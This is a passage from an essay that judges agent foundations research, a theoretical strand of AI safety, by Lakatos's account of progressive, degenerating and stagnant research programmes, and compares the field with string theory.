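- If it contradicts the conclusion but none of the stated premises, the proof has a hidden assumption that somebody must find.
- If it contradicts a premise but not the conclusion, the proof needs a better premise.
- If it contradicts both, the failed premise can become a condition of the theorem.

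The last response can exclude too much. Excluding every solid with a hole or tunnel protects the conjecture from some counterexamples, but it also excludes a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which satisfies the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Someone who kept adding exclusions would be left with the claim that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

Much of agent foundations looks healthy when judged this way. One example is the conjecture that any agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. Thornley's agent, which has gaps in its preferences and a rule for handling them, avoids such strategies without maximising expected utility. This counterexample exposes the conjecture's hidden assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

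Logical induction also fits the pattern. The old ban on Dutch books was too strict, so Garrabrant and colleagues changed the definition of exploiting a reasoner. Lakatos called ideas like this "proof-generated concepts" because people arrive at them by trying to prove something. The algorithm also turned out to have ten properties that nobody had aimed for. These are perhaps the programme's closest equivalent to Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, though they concern mathematics rather than the world.

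But Lakatos did criticise mathematical programmes, including Carnap's attempt to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised further problems, some of which Carnap solved, and his supporters could see steady progress. Lakatos thought they were drifting from the original question and had ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He didn't object to changing the problem if the new one was more interesting. A programme degenerates, he wrote, when its problems become less interesting, and in extreme cases its members solve only problems they created themselves.

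Some work in agent foundations is open to the criticism that it addresses problems created by its own assumptions. Theorists gave agents unlimited computing power and then needed reflective oracles to let such agents reason about each other. They considered agents that act only on proofs and then found that these agents couldn't approve their successors. Other problems, such as logical omniscience and Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth, clearly came from outside the programme. Solving the grain of truth problem was a real achievement in game theory, but it isn't obvious that it brought anyone closer to a safe machine.

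If the programme's researchers judged it only as mathematics, they would also give up their reason for doing it. Altair writes that his goal is "unequivocally, 100%" to reduce the danger from AI, and that the whole purpose of his research is to apply it eventually.

### The comparison with string theory

String theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny extended objects, has been in a similar position for much longer. One of Altair's critics compares the two fields, arguing that both have chosen subjects that can't be studied by experiment. Altair denies that this is true of his work.

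In *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009), Johansson and Matsubara reconstructed string theory in Lakatos's terms. In their version, the hard core is that the fundamental objects are extended, that quantum mechanics holds and that there is a symmetry between two families of particles. The protective belt includes the assumption that the theory's extra dimensions are too small to observe. The positive heuristic is to explain the variety of particles, unite gravity with the other forces and derive the constants of nature.

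String theorists had hoped to derive unique values for these constants, but found a vast number of possible combinations. Some responded by proposing many universes with different constants. Johansson and Matsubara regard this as the kind of change that marks a degenerating phase, because known facts forced it and nothing in the hard core suggested it. They call the programme degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, but also write that nobody can really call it either progressive or degenerating, since there have been no empirical developments to judge by. They also thought physicists had no progressive rival to move to.

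String theory has two advantages over agent foundations. Its hard core is a definite claim about nature, unlike the best candidate for a core in agent foundations. String theory also has to agree with everything physicists have already measured, so it can fail without new experiments. Nobody has a comparable list of measurements that a theory of agents must reproduce. But physicists may never reach the energies at which the effects of quantum gravity would be obvious, whereas AI developers produce more capable systems every year.

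### Is it merely stagnant?

Two opposite verdicts on one programme suggest that Lakatos's two categories, progressive and degenerating, may be too few. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a third, the stagnant programme, and sets four criteria for it. A stagnant programme makes no empirical progress because of circumstances its members can't control, so nobody can yet tell whether it is promising. Branahl intends the label to be neutral, and even to protect good research that people might otherwise abandon too soon.

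The first is that its members regard the lack of empirical progress as a problem and no longer think occasional successes fairly describe its record. Branahl sets no time limit, because disciplines differ on how long is too long. He takes the difficulty of setting one from Feyerabend, who asked of any deadline, "why not wait a bit longer?" People in and around agent foundations are divided. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* finds that none of the field's progress makes the goal feel any closer, while Altair is ready to wait several more years.

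To count as stagnant rather than degenerating, a programme must also have no rival that is making progress. Whether agent foundations meets this criterion depends on its aim. Few other fields seek a general mathematical theory of agency, but many people are trying to make AI safe by experimenting on existing models, and their results can at least show them to be wrong. The proposed hard core includes the claim about safety, so this comparison is hard to avoid.

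Third, the obstacle must be external, and the problem must be real. Branahl's clearest example comes from particle physics. Today's colliders reach energies of about 10⁴ GeV, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years, but some of the particles that theorists have proposed may appear only near 10¹⁵ GeV. The obstacle may therefore not be the theorists' fault.

Altair could say something similar about powerful agents, which don't exist yet and might be too dangerous to build for an experiment. But physicists can say how far their experiments are from the energies they need, whereas nobody can say how far today's systems are from the agents he has in mind. He could also study people and language models, but he has decided that they won't help him. Branahl also requires researchers to check their programme for pseudo-problems. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*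 points out that nobody has shown in a principled way that the field's goal is impossible. Failing to reach a goal doesn't show whether the question was a good one.

Finally, the work has to be too valuable to abandon, which Branahl judges by funding, social support and the number of active researchers. Particle physics has thousands of researchers and a proposed collider that would cost around $20 billion. Agent foundations is tiny by comparison, and MIRI, which started it, has moved on to other work. Defenders of agent foundations can answer that a problem's importance doesn't depend on how many people are paid to study it.

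The programme therefore meets some of the criteria at best. Another difficulty is that Branahl applies the category only where theories exist but the data to test them are not yet available. If researchers have plenty of unexplained data and no adequate theory, he argues, the fault lies with the theory, and they must change it or discard it. Physicists with a theory of quantum gravity lack data to test it against. People who study AI have the opposite problem, since language models produce more puzzling behaviour than anyone can explain, and Altair says he doesn't yet have a theory to check.
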